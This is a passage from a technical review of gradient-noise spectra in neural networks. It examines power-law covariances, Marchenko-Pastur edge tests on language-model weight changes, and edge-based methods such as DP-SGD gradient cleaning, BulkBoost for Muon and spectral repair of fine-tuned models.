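Accumulated noise cannot explain the straight line on log-log axes in these experiments, because the weights stayed fixed and the minibatches were fresh. Infinite-variance entries are an unlikely cause, given the results across minibatches. Unequal gradient lengths are also unlikely, because clipping caps the lengths and averaging 10,000 examples evens them out, and neither changed the exponent much. The remaining candidate is a true covariance whose eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law.

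Xie and colleagues suggest that this covariance also explains the heavy tails across parameters. This requires its top eigenvectors to be concentrated on certain parameters. If the eigenvectors pointed in random directions, each parameter's variance would combine all the eigenvalues, and the variances would be similar. Adam's effect on the spectrum is evidence for such concentration, because rescaling individual parameters would otherwise change the spectrum little.

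Learning cannot be the source of this pattern, since random networks and networks trained on random labels also show it. The data are a more plausible source. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) computed the covariance between pixels for five image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Beyond the ten or so largest eigenvalues, every spectrum fell as a power law with an exponent between 1 and 1.5. Most of the LeNet gradient exponents are within that range, between 1.2 and 1.45.

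Levi and Oz also fitted a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law, which the gradient tests did not do. They generated Gaussian data whose true covariance has long-range correlations between coordinates, controlled by one adjustable exponent. The sample spectra of these data closely matched the bulk of the image spectra, in both the power law and the density of eigenvalues. The plain law fitted only uncorrelated Gaussian data. Adding more white noise to images of clothing lowered the exponent continuously from about 1.25 to 0, where all true eigenvalues are equal. A later version of the paper, *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets*, reduces the generalised law for such a covariance to one equation for the Stieltjes transform.

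A rough calculation shows how gradients could inherit this exponent. If a layer's backward signals were independent of its inputs, the eigenvalues of the gradients' second moment would be all the products $\mu_j \nu_i$, where $\mu_j$ and $\nu_i$ are the eigenvalues for the backward signals and the inputs. For $\nu_i = i^{-s}$, the number of products above a small value $t$ is about

$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\mu_j}{t}\right)^{1/s} = t^{-1/s} \sum_j \mu_j^{1/s} .$$

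This is again a power law with exponent $s$ if only a limited number of backward directions matter. Real backward signals depend on the class of the input, so the independence assumption holds only approximately.

Inheritance from images cannot be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also found a power law on Avila, a dataset for identifying the copyists of a medieval Bible from the layout of its pages. Each example has only ten numbers, so its data covariance has at most ten eigenvalues and cannot directly supply a power law over hundreds of ranks. (The evidence for Avila is a plot, without a reported test statistic.)

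The network's nonlinearity may account for the rest. In the ReLU networks that Takeishi and colleagues analysed, the three groups of Fisher eigenvalues for ten white-noise inputs fall in steps, with an average exponent of about 1.2 from rank 1 to rank 65, although the inputs have no structure. Inputs with unequal variances would smooth the steps into something closer to a line.

Tests on linear networks support the same conclusion, but less clearly. A four-layer linear network failed the test with a distance of 0.0445, and adding ReLU reduced the distance to 0.015. However, according to the paper's text, even a two-layer linear network has a power-law covariance, but according to a figure caption, the power law disappears in fully linear networks.

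*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), an earlier study from the same group, found power-law Hessian spectra with exponents near 1 in trained LeNets and offered a more general explanation based on maximum entropy. A power law has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given minimum and a given average logarithm. This leaves open why the average logarithm should be the only constraint. The test also rejected power laws for the Hessians of random LeNets but did not reject them for the gradient covariances of random LeNets, so an explanation that depends on training cannot explain the gradient spectra.

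Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, treat the power laws in data, activations and Hessians as one phenomenon that needs a common theory. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the power law appears in the gradient covariance, but they use the gaps between the covariance's eigenvalues to draw a conclusion about the stability of the directions in which training moves. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, extend the Hessian work to larger models. They report power-law Hessian spectra in well-trained language models, and found that the spectrum predicted how well a model generalised during training, where the usual measures of sharpness were nearly useless.

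## Language models: spectra across examples and across training steps

The formal tests on image classifiers used networks with tens of thousands of parameters. In language models, researchers have measured the spectrum of gradients for separate text sequences at fixed weights, and the spectrum of successive weight changes during training. Neither spectrum looks like that of white noise, but researchers have explicitly compared only the weight-change spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur law. Its misfit could come from the steady drift of the weights during training rather than from gradient noise.

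### Gradients of separate text sequences

Liu and colleagues trained a series of language models, each adding a design change to the one before. The models in the main series have 12 layers, and larger versions have 36 or 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward step. The researchers computed one gradient per text sequence, usually for the weight matrix that passes the result of the last attention step to the rest of the network. They used 512 sequences for the measurements on 12-layer models.

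The matrix is 768 × 768, or 589,824 weights, so $q$ is 1,152. If the gradients were white noise, the largest non-zero eigenvalue would exceed the smallest by only about 13%. This prediction depends only on the number of weights and sequences, so every 12-layer variant should give the same nearly flat spectrum.

Liu and colleagues found clearly different gradient spectra for different variants, though they did not compare the spectra with the Marchenko-Pastur law. Within one model, the spectra of four weight matrices also differed in how strongly the leading singular values dominated and in the shape of the tail. The mean gradient was not subtracted, but this would hardly affect the tail. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since three runs of one model with different random seeds gave almost identical gradient spectra.

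Some design changes affected the gradient spectrum more than the activation spectrum. One restricted attention to a sliding window of nearby text, and another added a separate pathway that feeds information about each token into the attention layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that such changes alter how information moves through the network more than what the network represents.

In the first case, however, the sequences grew from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens at the same step as the design change, so each gradient became an average over 64 times as many tokens. Suppose the mean gradient accounts for 5% of the average squared length of the short-sequence gradients, and the noise from different tokens is independent. With the longer sequences, the mean gradient would account for 77%, even if the model were unchanged. Part of the reported change in the gradient spectrum could therefore come from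 the longer sequences.

Liu and colleagues found that models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had different activation spectra, and that the tail of the activation spectrum early in training predicted which batch size would need the fewest tokens. They report no comparable result for gradients. They measured each gradient on a single held-out sequence, so the training batch size could affect the gradient spectrum only through its effect on the weights.

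They also analyse a toy model that learns several patterns independently, each at its own rate $\kappa$. After time $t$, the variance of the gradients along a pattern is proportional to $\kappa^2 e^{-2\kappa t}$, so a quickly learned pattern has a large variance at first and almost none later. With rates of 4 and 1, the faster pattern starts with 16 times the variance of the slower one. The variances are equal at $t \approx 0.46$, and by $t = 1$ the slower pattern has 25 times the variance of the faster one. In this model, learning alone makes the eigenvalues unequal and changes their order.

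A power law does appear in a different Fisher matrix, which measures how small changes in a model's activations affect its next-token probabilities. At the last layer, this matrix is the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score each token, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports that the matrix's $k$-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as $1/k$ for $k$ between 2 and 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

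Picozzi's matrix describes a model's predictions, not its parameters. To get the Fisher matrix for the weights below the output layer, one would multiply this matrix on both sides by the derivatives of the final activations with respect to those weights, then average over contexts. Either step can change the exponent, so Picozzi's result is not evidence of a power law in the parameter gradients.

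### Ten successive weight changes

The most direct comparison with the Marchenko-Pastur law uses the changes that training makes to the weights. Xu studied a 51-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, whose training data switched from one web-text dataset to another partway through. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Xu grouped the weight changes into windows of ten, with each change measured over 200 training steps.

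Xu splits a window's ten singular values at a point where the ratio between neighbouring values is large, and treats the values below the split as noise. This leaves about eight noise eigenvalues. Their relative spread was 0.69 in one TinyStories window and between 0.26 and 0.50 in GPT-2.

For white noise, the relative spread should be about $\sqrt{10/p}$. For the TinyStories model, Xu gives $p$ as 163 million, although the model has only 51 million parameters. The larger number gives

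$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{163{,}150{,}848}} \approx 0.00025 ,$$

and the smaller one gives 0.00044. Xu's stated prediction is about 0.001. Xu also reports that the observed spreads exceed the prediction by a factor of 229 to 576, but dividing the quoted spreads by 0.001 gives 260 to 688. The corrected prediction raises these factors to between 900 and 2,800, so the changes are even further from white noise than Xu reports.

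Another way to express the misfit is to ask what effective dimension $d$ would produce the observed spread. Solving $\sqrt{10/d}$ for each value gives:

| Window | Observed spread | White-noise spread | Ratio | Effective dimension needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.69 | 0.00025 | 2,800 | 21 |
| GPT-2, upper end | 0.50 | 0.00028 | 1,800 | 40 |
| GPT-2, lower end | 0.26 | 0.00028 | 920 | 150 |

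The first row is only a rough guide, because at a spread of 0.69 the semicircle approximation would include negative eigenvalues. If the changes were independent samples of noise, the cosine between two of them would typically be between 0.08 and 0.22. These effective dimensions are far below the roughly 10,000 that *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu's companion paper, assumes for noise under Adam. But such low values are possible, since the power law that Xie and colleagues fitted to LeNet gradients has an effective dimension of about 11.

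Xu also proposes a less demanding measurement that stores only 100 random projections of each change. In tests, this altered the ratio at the gap by about 6% on average in GPT-2 and 7% in the TinyStories model. It would be unsuitable for testing the Marchenko-Pastur law, because ten white-noise vectors projected onto 100 random directions have a relative spread of $\sqrt{10/100} \approx 0.32$ regardless of the model's parameter count, and this is within the range for GPT-2.

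### Noise or drift

A spread estimated from eight eigenvalues is imprecise, and its standard error would be about 27% if the eigenvalues were independent and normally distributed. Neighbouring windows add little information because they share nine of their ten changes, and all 59 changes from GPT-2 fill fewer than six non-overlapping windows. This imprecision cannot explain a factor of a thousand, but it is too large for us to conclude anything about the shape of the noise spectrum, such as whether it follows a power law.

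Correlation over time is a more serious problem. Suppose the noise is exactly white across parameters, but each change has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, $0.3^2$ with the one after that, and so on. In a very high dimension, the Gram matrix has entries proportional to $0.3^{|i-j|}$. Its lowest eight eigenvalues have a relative spread of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.6 raises this to 0.63. Correlation over time could therefore account for nearly all of the spread Xu observed, even if no direction in parameter space were noisier than another.

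Optimiser momentum alone would not produce correlations this strong. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, white gradient noise gives neighbouring 200-step changes a correlation of only about 2.5%. Drift during training is a more likely source, because the average gradient can point in a similar direction for thousands of steps. Weight decay adds to this drift. At the TinyStories model's peak learning rate, it shrinks every weight by almost 10% over 200 steps, and the direction of this shrinkage is nearly the same each time. A varying learning rate also makes some weight changes larger than others, which spreads the eigenvalues even if the changes are all perpendicular.

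A different experiment could separate noise from drift by briefly training several copies of a model from the same checkpoint, each on different minibatches. Their drift would be nearly the same at first, so subtracting the average change would leave mostly noise, with one nearly independent sample from each copy.

### Does Adam cause the structure?

Xu attributes the wide spread to Adam but did not repeat the measurement with another optimiser. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Adam's rescaling moved the spectrum away from a power law, which gives some reason to doubt Xu's explanation. The companion paper is also inconsistent on this point. It argues that a value of $\beta_2$ near 1, which gives Adam a long memory of squared gradients, makes the noise nearly equal in all directions, but in the formula that follows, the inequality between directions grows as $1/(1-\beta_2)$.

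*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Xu analysed the total displacement from the starting weights in a TinyStories model with an added memory task. Under AdamW, one direction accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared displacement in every block. Xu calls this direction the backbone and concludes that the optimiser creates it.

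Pure noise would give almost the same figure. For a long random walk in a very high dimension, measured from its starting point without subtracting the mean, the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/(2k-1)^2$, so the top direction holds $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the total. Xu also rescaled every displacement to the same length, after which the top two directions held about 71% and 12%. A random walk rescaled the same way gives 69% and 13%. The size of the top share is therefore not evidence for a special direction, although this agreement does not establish that training is a random walk.

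The comparison with plain stochastic gradient descent also does not suggest that Adam causes the one-directional movement, because the paths without Adam were nearly straight lines and so even more concentrated in one direction. When Xu varied $\beta_2$, the top share was between 63% and 68% for values from 0.8 to 0.99, and fell to 52% at zero. But in the run at zero, the weights moved about 2,000 times as far and the model failed the memory task, so it is a poor control. All these results concern accumulated displacement, and the spread of the noise eigenvalues under other optimisers remains unmeasured.

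### The BBP threshold in very high dimensions

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu argues that the BBP threshold hardly matters for windows of ten changes. Xu puts the threshold for a signal's singular value at $\nu(9p)^{1/4}$, where $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter. The smallest measured singular value was between 8 and 63 times this threshold, so Xu concludes that all ten singular values are signal.

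The comparison does not support that conclusion. The threshold applies to the strength of the signal by itself, but a measured singular value also includes noise. With no signal at all, every singular value would be close to $\nu\sqrt p$, and its ratio to the threshold would be

$$\frac{\nu\sqrt p}{\nu(9p)^{1/4}} = \left(\frac{p}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 65$$

for the 163 million parameters that Xu uses. Pure noise would therefore pass this test by a wider margin than any of the measured windows. There is also an arithmetic error in the paper's worked example, which gives a threshold of about 1.3 where the numbers in the formula multiply to about 0.000003.

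A better argument for the same conclusion is the low threshold calculated earlier, about 0.003% of the total noise variance, but that figure assumes white noise. For noise with effective dimension $d$, a direction separates from the bulk of $n$ samples when its share of the total noise variance exceeds roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nd}} .$$

With ten samples and an effective dimension between 21 and 150, the required share is about 3% to 7%. This is high enough to matter if the lower eigenvalues in Xu's windows are independent noise.

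Xu interprets these lower eigenvalues differently in two papers. In the first, Xu treats them as noise and uses their spread as evidence that the noise is structured. In the companion paper, Xu treats them as weaker signal, in which case their spread is not evidence about the noise.

The position of the boundary is also uncertain. The first paper counts two signal directions in the TinyStories model and three in GPT-2. In the companion paper, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values most often comes after the first value in TinyStories and after the second in GPT-2. The higher counts come from choosing the ratio that best tracks the validation loss. Moving the boundary changes which eigenvalues count as noise, and therefore the measured spread.

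### A small example with MNIST gradients

An informal forum post, *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, shows how easily such spectra mislead. The experimenter recorded the gradient at every step while training a small network on MNIST for two epochs, about 2,000 steps. The full matrix was too large to analyse, so the experimenter sampled 400 gradients at random and counted the singular values above 10% of the largest. The count averaged 92.5 over ten repetitions.

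A sample of 400 gradients has at most 400 non-zero singular values, so this count is 23% of the maximum. The post instead compares the count with the 2,000 singular values that the full matrix could have, which gives about 5%, and calls this a small fraction. The post's view does have some support, because the count hardly changed between 300 and 400 samples, and the sampled directions also captured most of the other gradients.

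The count is still far below what white noise would give. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, all 400 singular values would exceed the cut-off in any network with more than about 600 parameters. If the $k$-th eigenvalue fell as $1/k$, about 100 would exceed it, which is close to the observed number, but a single count is not enough to distinguish a power law from other shapes.

One commenter pointed out that gradients shrink during training, and gave an example in which the $n$-th update has length $1/n$. Only ten of a thousand singular values then reach the 10% cut-off, even though the updates are all perpendicular to each other. Another commenter applied the cut-off to 400 saved copies of a different network's weights and found only five singular values above it, the same number that a random walk measured from its starting point would give.

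## Using the Marchenko-Pastur edge to separate signal from noise in a layer's gradient

Several recent methods use the Marchenko-Pastur edge to change a model's updates. They treat the singular values of a layer's gradient or weight-change matrix differently depending on whether they are above or below the edge. If such a method works, that is only indirect evidence that the spectrum follows the law, because a cutoff in roughly the right place may help for other reasons.

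### Signal plus noise in one layer

Suppose the gradient of a layer with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs is

$$G = S + N,$$

where $S$ is a signal with few non-zero singular values and the entries of $N$ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without a signal, the largest singular value is close to the noise edge, $\sigma(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, restate the standard results for what noise does to a signal. If $S$ has a singular value $\lambda$ above $\sigma (mn)^{1/4}$, the noisy matrix has a singular value near

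$$\sqrt{\left(\lambda + \frac{m\sigma^2}{\lambda}\right)\left(\lambda + \frac{n\sigma^2}{\lambda}\right)} .$$

Below that threshold, the BBP transition for this model, the signal produces no outlier. Noise also rotates the singular vectors. In a square matrix, the squared cosine between a true singular vector and its noisy counterpart is $1 - n\sigma^2/\lambda^2$ above the threshold and close to zero below it.

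For a 768-by-768 layer, $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so the threshold is $27.7\sigma$ and the edge is $55.4\sigma$.

| True singular value | Largest observed singular value | Squared cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|
| $10\sigma$ | $55.4\sigma$ (the edge) | 0 |
| $27.7\sigma$ | $55.4\sigma$ (the edge) | 0 |
| $40\sigma$ | $59.2\sigma$ | 0.52 |
| $48\sigma$ | $64.0\sigma$ | 0.67 |
| $100\sigma$ | $107.7\sigma$ | 0.92 |

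A signal at the threshold is much weaker than the noise as a whole, with a sum of squared entries only 0.13% as large.

The best place to cut is not exactly at the edge. Dropping a component leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2$. Keeping its noisy version, with observed singular value $y = \lambda + n\sigma^2/\lambda$, leaves

$$\lambda^2 + y^2 - 2\lambda y\left(1 - \frac{n\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\right).$$

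This is smaller than $\lambda^2$ only if $\lambda > \sqrt{3n}\,\sigma$, or equivalently $y > (4/\sqrt3)\,\sigma\sqrt n$. Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived this threshold in 2014. For the 768-by-768 layer it is $64\sigma$, about 15% above the edge. The threshold is higher than the edge because a component just above the edge has a singular vector that is still mostly noise.

### Why minibatch noise need not fit the model

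For a fully connected layer, a minibatch gradient averages the outer products of backward signals $\delta_i$ and input activities $h_i$ over its $B$ examples:

$$G = \frac1B \sum_{i=1}^B \delta_i h_i^\top .$$

With 64 images, $G$ has at most 64 non-zero singular values, whereas white noise in a 768-by-768 matrix has 768. Language models avoid this limit because every token contributes a term to $G$, so 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens give 32,768 terms.

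Averaging many terms makes noise with finite variance more Gaussian, but it does not make the noise equally strong in all directions. Suppose one direction of the input activities carries 10% of the noise variance. The squared entries of the noise add up to about $768^2\sigma^2$, so this direction alone produces a singular value of about

$$\sqrt{0.1}\times 768\,\sigma \approx 243\sigma .$$

That is more than four times the edge, although the matrix contains no signal. Noise in the other directions is weaker than the average $\sigma$, so the edge is too high for them and can hide a detectable signal. Both errors are likely in practice, since Xie and colleagues found very unequal noise variances in their tests on image classifiers.

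### Private training, where the noise is known

Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a length of at most $C$, sums the clipped gradients, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{DP}C$ to every entry, and divides by the batch size $B$. The noise level is therefore exactly $\sigma = \sigma_{DP}C/B$, and the Marchenko-Pastur law holds for the added noise for any network.

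Dadsetan and Rudzicz plotted the singular values of a layer's gradient in the language model RoBERTa before and after this step. The original singular values fell quickly towards zero. In one case, they were all below the detection threshold, and the noisy spectrum closely followed the Marchenko-Pastur prediction for pure noise. In another, some exceeded the threshold, and the largest noisy singular values rose above the bulk as predicted.

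They then tested whether undoing this distortion speeds up training. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains two thin matrices per layer instead of the full weight matrix. Before each update, they shrank the singular values of each noisy gradient with a formula by Andrey Shabalin and Andrew Nobel, which removes components at the noise level. They left a layer's gradient unchanged if its largest singular value was below 1.02 times the edge, and rescaled every cleaned gradient to its original length. The cleaning uses only the already noisy gradient, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

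The theory assumes that both dimensions of the matrix are large, but LoRA's matrices have one small dimension. The edge formula still works reasonably well for them. For pure noise in a 16-by-768 matrix, the edge is $31.7\sigma$ and the largest singular value is typically within about $1\sigma$ of it. The assumption of a low-rank signal is more doubtful when there are only 16 singular values.

Cleaning improved accuracy after 200 steps in all eight comparisons, which covered four language-understanding tasks and two sizes of RoBERTa. The smaller model's accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 41.1% to 71.2%. Cleaned runs needed 16% to 75% fewer steps to match the accuracy that ordinary private training reached at step 200. By step 400 the differences were below four percentage points, and one cleaned run was slightly worse (88.4% against 88.8%),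 so the main benefit is faster training. In text-generation tests with models of up to 4 billion parameters, cleaning matched or improved the result after 50 steps on 49 of 50 measures.

These results support using the edge to separate out only the added noise. The shortened gradients also contain ordinary minibatch noise, which this method treats as part of the signal.

### Muon, where the noise is measured

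In ordinary training, researchers have to estimate $\sigma$. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, from October 2026, does so by splitting each minibatch into two halves with average gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$. The halves have the same expected gradient, so the signal cancels in

$$Z = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{2}.$$

The gradient from each half has twice the noise variance of the full minibatch gradient, so $Z$ has the same noise covariance as the full gradient. The average squared entry of $Z$ therefore estimates $\sigma^2$.

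Muon acts on a momentum matrix rather than directly on this gradient, and it replaces every singular value of that matrix with 1. Momentum averages out much of the noise. With the study's momentum coefficient of 0.95, and assuming independent noise at each step, the noise level in the momentum matrix settles at about 17% of $\sigma$. For a 768-by-768 layer, this lowers the edge from $55.4\sigma$ to about $9.7\sigma$.

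The study applied this edge to the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia during further training on three kinds of text. About 94% to 97% of the singular values were below the edge. To test whether the corresponding directions contained signal, the study measured their alignment with an independent gradient averaged over 512 sequences. Individual directions above the edge were 19 to 87 times as strongly aligned with this reference as those below it. But the directions below the edge together supplied 10% to 64% of the total alignment of Muon's update, and their combined contribution was positive in every matrix.

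The proposed optimiser, BulkBoost, gives directions below the edge four times the weight of those above it, then rescales the update to its original length. If 5% of the directions are above the edge, their weight falls from 1 to 0.26, while the weight of the others rises only to 1.02. This is nearly the opposite of denoising, because it suppresses the directions that count as signal under the law.

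In tests on five model sizes and six text collections, BulkBoost reached a lower final loss than standard Muon in 24 of 30 cases. The average improvement was only 0.077% of the loss before this training began. Where it helped, BulkBoost reached Muon's final loss with about 8% fewer tokens, but each step took 36% to 50% longer in the three largest models, so it did not save time.

The benefit probably does not come from removing noise. Giving more weight to the directions below the edge reduced the loss in five of six single-update tests, although the gradients predicted a worse result in all six. Those predictions do not account for curvature. If the loss curves sharply along the leading directions, a full Muon step may overshoot there, and a smaller step would help even if those directions were pure signal.

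### How Muon responds to white and structured noise

The positive alignment below the edge might seem to contradict the white-noise model, but the model predicts it. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, calculated what Muon does on average to a weak signal $S$ in white noise. (This is Xiaohui Xie, not the first author of the study of image classifiers.) If $P$ denotes the replacement of all singular values with ones, then

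$$\mathbb{E}\,P(S + N) \approx \frac{c}{\sigma}\,S, \qquad c \approx \frac{8}{3\pi\sqrt n}$$

for a large $n$-by-$n$ layer. With $n = 768$, $c$ is about 0.031. A signal with a single singular value of $5\sigma$ is far below the detection threshold of $27.7\sigma$, but its direction still receives an average weight of 0.15 in Muon's update. A random direction would typically receive a weight of about 0.04, with either sign. The weak signal produces no outlier and is spread thinly over many noisy singular vectors. The edge therefore marks the point at which a single direction becomes identifiable, and useful signal can remain below it.

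The formula also shows that near a minimum where noise dominates, Muon's average update is an ordinary gradient step with a different learning rate. But its updates fluctuate more. For large square matrices, their variance is 39% higher than that of a plain gradient step with the same average effect. Over many steps, a momentum coefficient of 0.95 reduces this excess to about 8%.

Xie checked the prediction against real gradient noise by freezing a small transformer trained on Shakespeare and storing 8,192 minibatch gradients for six weight matrices. The noise was neither Gaussian nor equally strong in all directions. For the attention matrices late in training, the excess variance was 42% to 45% without momentum, compared with a predicted 39%, and 19% with a momentum coefficient of 0.95, compared with a predicted 8%.

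In simulations, the average gradient explained most of the remaining difference for the attention matrices. Gaussian noise with the measured covariance and no average gradient gave results close to the white-noise prediction when momentum was high. Adding the measured average gradient brought the results close to the real values. In the rectangular feed-forward matrices, the unequal noise variances also mattered. A white-noise formula can therefore predict the total fluctuation of Muon's updates fairly well even when the noise is not white. It is less suitable for deciding which singular values are signal, because a single strong noise direction can exceed the edge.

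In *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result about the average update but drew a different conclusion. When the signal is weak and the noise is white, Muon scales every direction of the average gradient by the same factor, so it has no advantage over a plain gradient step with a different learning rate. Any such advantage must come from structure in the noise.

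They studied this structure in a model that learns to match questions with answers, where some questions are much rarer than others. Each question has its own column in the gradient. At fixed weights, that column is a fixed vector multiplied by the number of times the question appears in the minibatch, so an absent question gives a column of zeros. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 possible answers, the gradient has a million entries, but their noise depends on only 1,000 random counts. The counts also have unequal variances, with a question that makes up 10% of the data having about 90 times the count variance of one that makes up 0.1%.

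This structure changes what Muon learns. Suppose there are only two questions, and the rare one makes up 1% of the data. Without momentum and with a batch size of 32, the model's preference for the correct answer grows about 2.6 times as fast for the common question as for the rare one. Chen and colleagues showed that the two preferences grow at the same long-run rate when the batch size is above 69. There is no such threshold with white noise, because no question is ever missing from a batch. Their model is much simpler than a language model, but tokens missing from a minibatch create the same kind of zero columns in the gradient of an embedding table, which stores one vector for each token.

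A method can also separate signal from noise without assuming that the noise is white. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, assume only that the signal keeps the same directions over time, while the noise averages to zero, has bounded variance and is uncorrelated between steps. They prove that a longer momentum average shrinks the noise while preserving the signal. With a momentum coefficient of 0.95, their upper bound on the largest noise singular value falls by a factor of 2.5. If the noise is independent at each step with a constant covariance, its standard deviation falls by a factor of 6.2, even if some directions are much noisier than others.

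Li and colleagues tested this on gradients from a small GPT model with its weights frozen partway through training. As they increased momentum, the smaller singular values shrank more than the leading ones, and the noise fell by more than the theorem guarantees. Signal here means whatever persists over time, so momentum would also shrink a large singular value produced by uneven noise.

### Fine-tuning, where the noise is inferred

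Researchers know least about the noise when they have only the model's weights from before and after training. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) used the Marchenko-Pastur edge to repair language models that had lost other abilities during fine-tuning. They treated each layer's total weight change as a low-rank improvement plus white noise accumulated over many training steps.

They estimated $\sigma$ from the median singular value of the weight change, assuming that the signal affects only a few singular values. For a square matrix, the Gavish-Donoho threshold is 2.86 times the median. They set every singular value below this threshold to zero and added the remaining change back to the original weights. The method needs no data or further training, but it doesn't measure the noise independently.

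In the one matrix they report a fit for, 30 of 3,072 singular values were above the cut. They scored the spectrum as a 93.1% match with the Marchenko-Pastur law, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.069. The usual 5% significance limit for 3,072 independent values is about 0.025, and the appropriate limit is even lower because the law was fitted to the same spectrum, as in the gradient tests on image classifiers. By this measure, the weight change resembles white noise but does not follow the law.

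In one type of attention matrix, singular values below the edge accounted for 91% of the squared weight change in Qwen3.5-4B but only 2.5% in Llama-3.2-3B. Such a large difference would be surprising if both changes consisted of a few signals plus similar training noise. Abro and Tahir suggest that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning may be responsible, but they did not test this.

The repair often worked well. Fine-tuning Qwen on medical questions reduced its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair raised it to 81.6% and kept the improvement on medical questions. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which does not use the spectrum, raised GSM8K accuracy slightly more, to 85.9%, with almost the same medical accuracy.

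Across 14 fine-tuned models and nine other tests, spectral repair recovered an average of 81% of the lost accuracy and kept 73% of the accuracy gained on other tests. Weight averaging recovered 76% and kept 56%. Spectral repair did better on most Qwen models, while weight averaging did better on four of the seven Llama models. Each fine-tuning setting had only one random seed.

The repair also partly restored safety behaviour in one Llama model, where fine-tuning had reduced refusals of harmful requests from 88% to 75.5% and the repair raised them to 84%. In one Qwen model, refusals rose from 95% to 99.5% with fine-tuning and fell to 91.5% after the repair, below the original level.

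### Does a useful edge mean that the law holds?

If these improvements depended on the law, moving the cut away from its predicted position should reduce them. The Muon study tested a version of BulkBoost that ignores the noise and always treats the top 5% of singular values as above the edge. This version beat standard Muon in 23 of 30 cases, with an average improvement of 0.073%. The version that calculates the edge beat it in 24, with an average improvement of 0.077%. When the two versions were compared directly, the version that calculates the edge did better in 10 cases, did worse in 6 and tied in 14. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from treating a small group of leading directions differently.

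To compare repair methods fairly, Abro and Tahir lowered their cut in two models so that more of the weight change survived. Their overall score for recovery and preservation rose from 72.6 to 81.5 in the Qwen model and from 79.5 to 90.4 in the Llama model. The Gavish-Donoho cut is the best hard cut for reconstructing a low-rank signal in white noise, so these results suggest either that the discarded part contained useful signal or that accurate reconstruction is the wrong goal. At equal overall size, the spectral cut still beat weight averaging in both models. This is evidence that the leading directions matter, but not that the rest is white noise.

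The edge can be a useful reference point, but that is not evidence that minibatch noise follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. The law justifies the edge's exact position only in private training, where it describes the noise that the algorithm adds.

The split minibatches could provide a more direct test. The half-difference $Z$ contains no signal, so if the law holds, its singular values should follow the Marchenko-Pastur curve, with none far above the edge. The edge-based version of BulkBoost already calculates $Z$ at every step, but uses only the average size of its entries.

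## Outlier eigenvalues and the directions in which training moves

Measured spectra support the existence of outlier eigenvalues in classifiers, at least for networks with few classes, and gradients often point along the outlier directions. However, experiments that remove part of each update show that training progress comes mostly from other directions. This conflicts with the idea that the outliers are signal and the bulk is noise, under which the network should learn mainly along the outlier directions.

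### Gradients that point along the outliers

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained several image classifiers with small minibatches and repeatedly compared the full gradient $g$ with the Hessian. For $k$ classes, they took the $k$ Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and measured how much of the gradient lies in their span, the top subspace:

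$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{top}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2} .$$

This fraction started small and soon rose to nearly 1. One of the networks, a fully connected classifier for MNIST digits, has about 90,000 parameters, so a random direction would have about 0.01% of its squared length in the top ten directions.

In a wider range of networks, they measured the cosine between $g$ and $Hg$, which takes much less computation. If all eigenvalues outside the top subspace are close to zero, $Hg$ lies almost entirely inside it, so the cosine can't exceed $\sqrt{f_{\text{top}}}$. The average cosines for the classifiers were between 0.86 and 0.97, which implies that at least 74% of the gradient's squared length was in the top subspace. Networks trained on random labels had the lowest average but still reached 0.86, so strong alignment does not require a real relation between images and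 labels.

The top subspace also changed slowly. The subspace reached after about 100 steps still overlapped substantially with the top subspace hundreds of steps later, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated rapidly within the top subspace.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, offered an explanation for the alignment. They measured the gradient of each class's logit and found that it was similar across examples but nearly perpendicular to the gradients of other classes' logits. The loss gradient and the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian are both built from these logit gradients, so they share a few directions.

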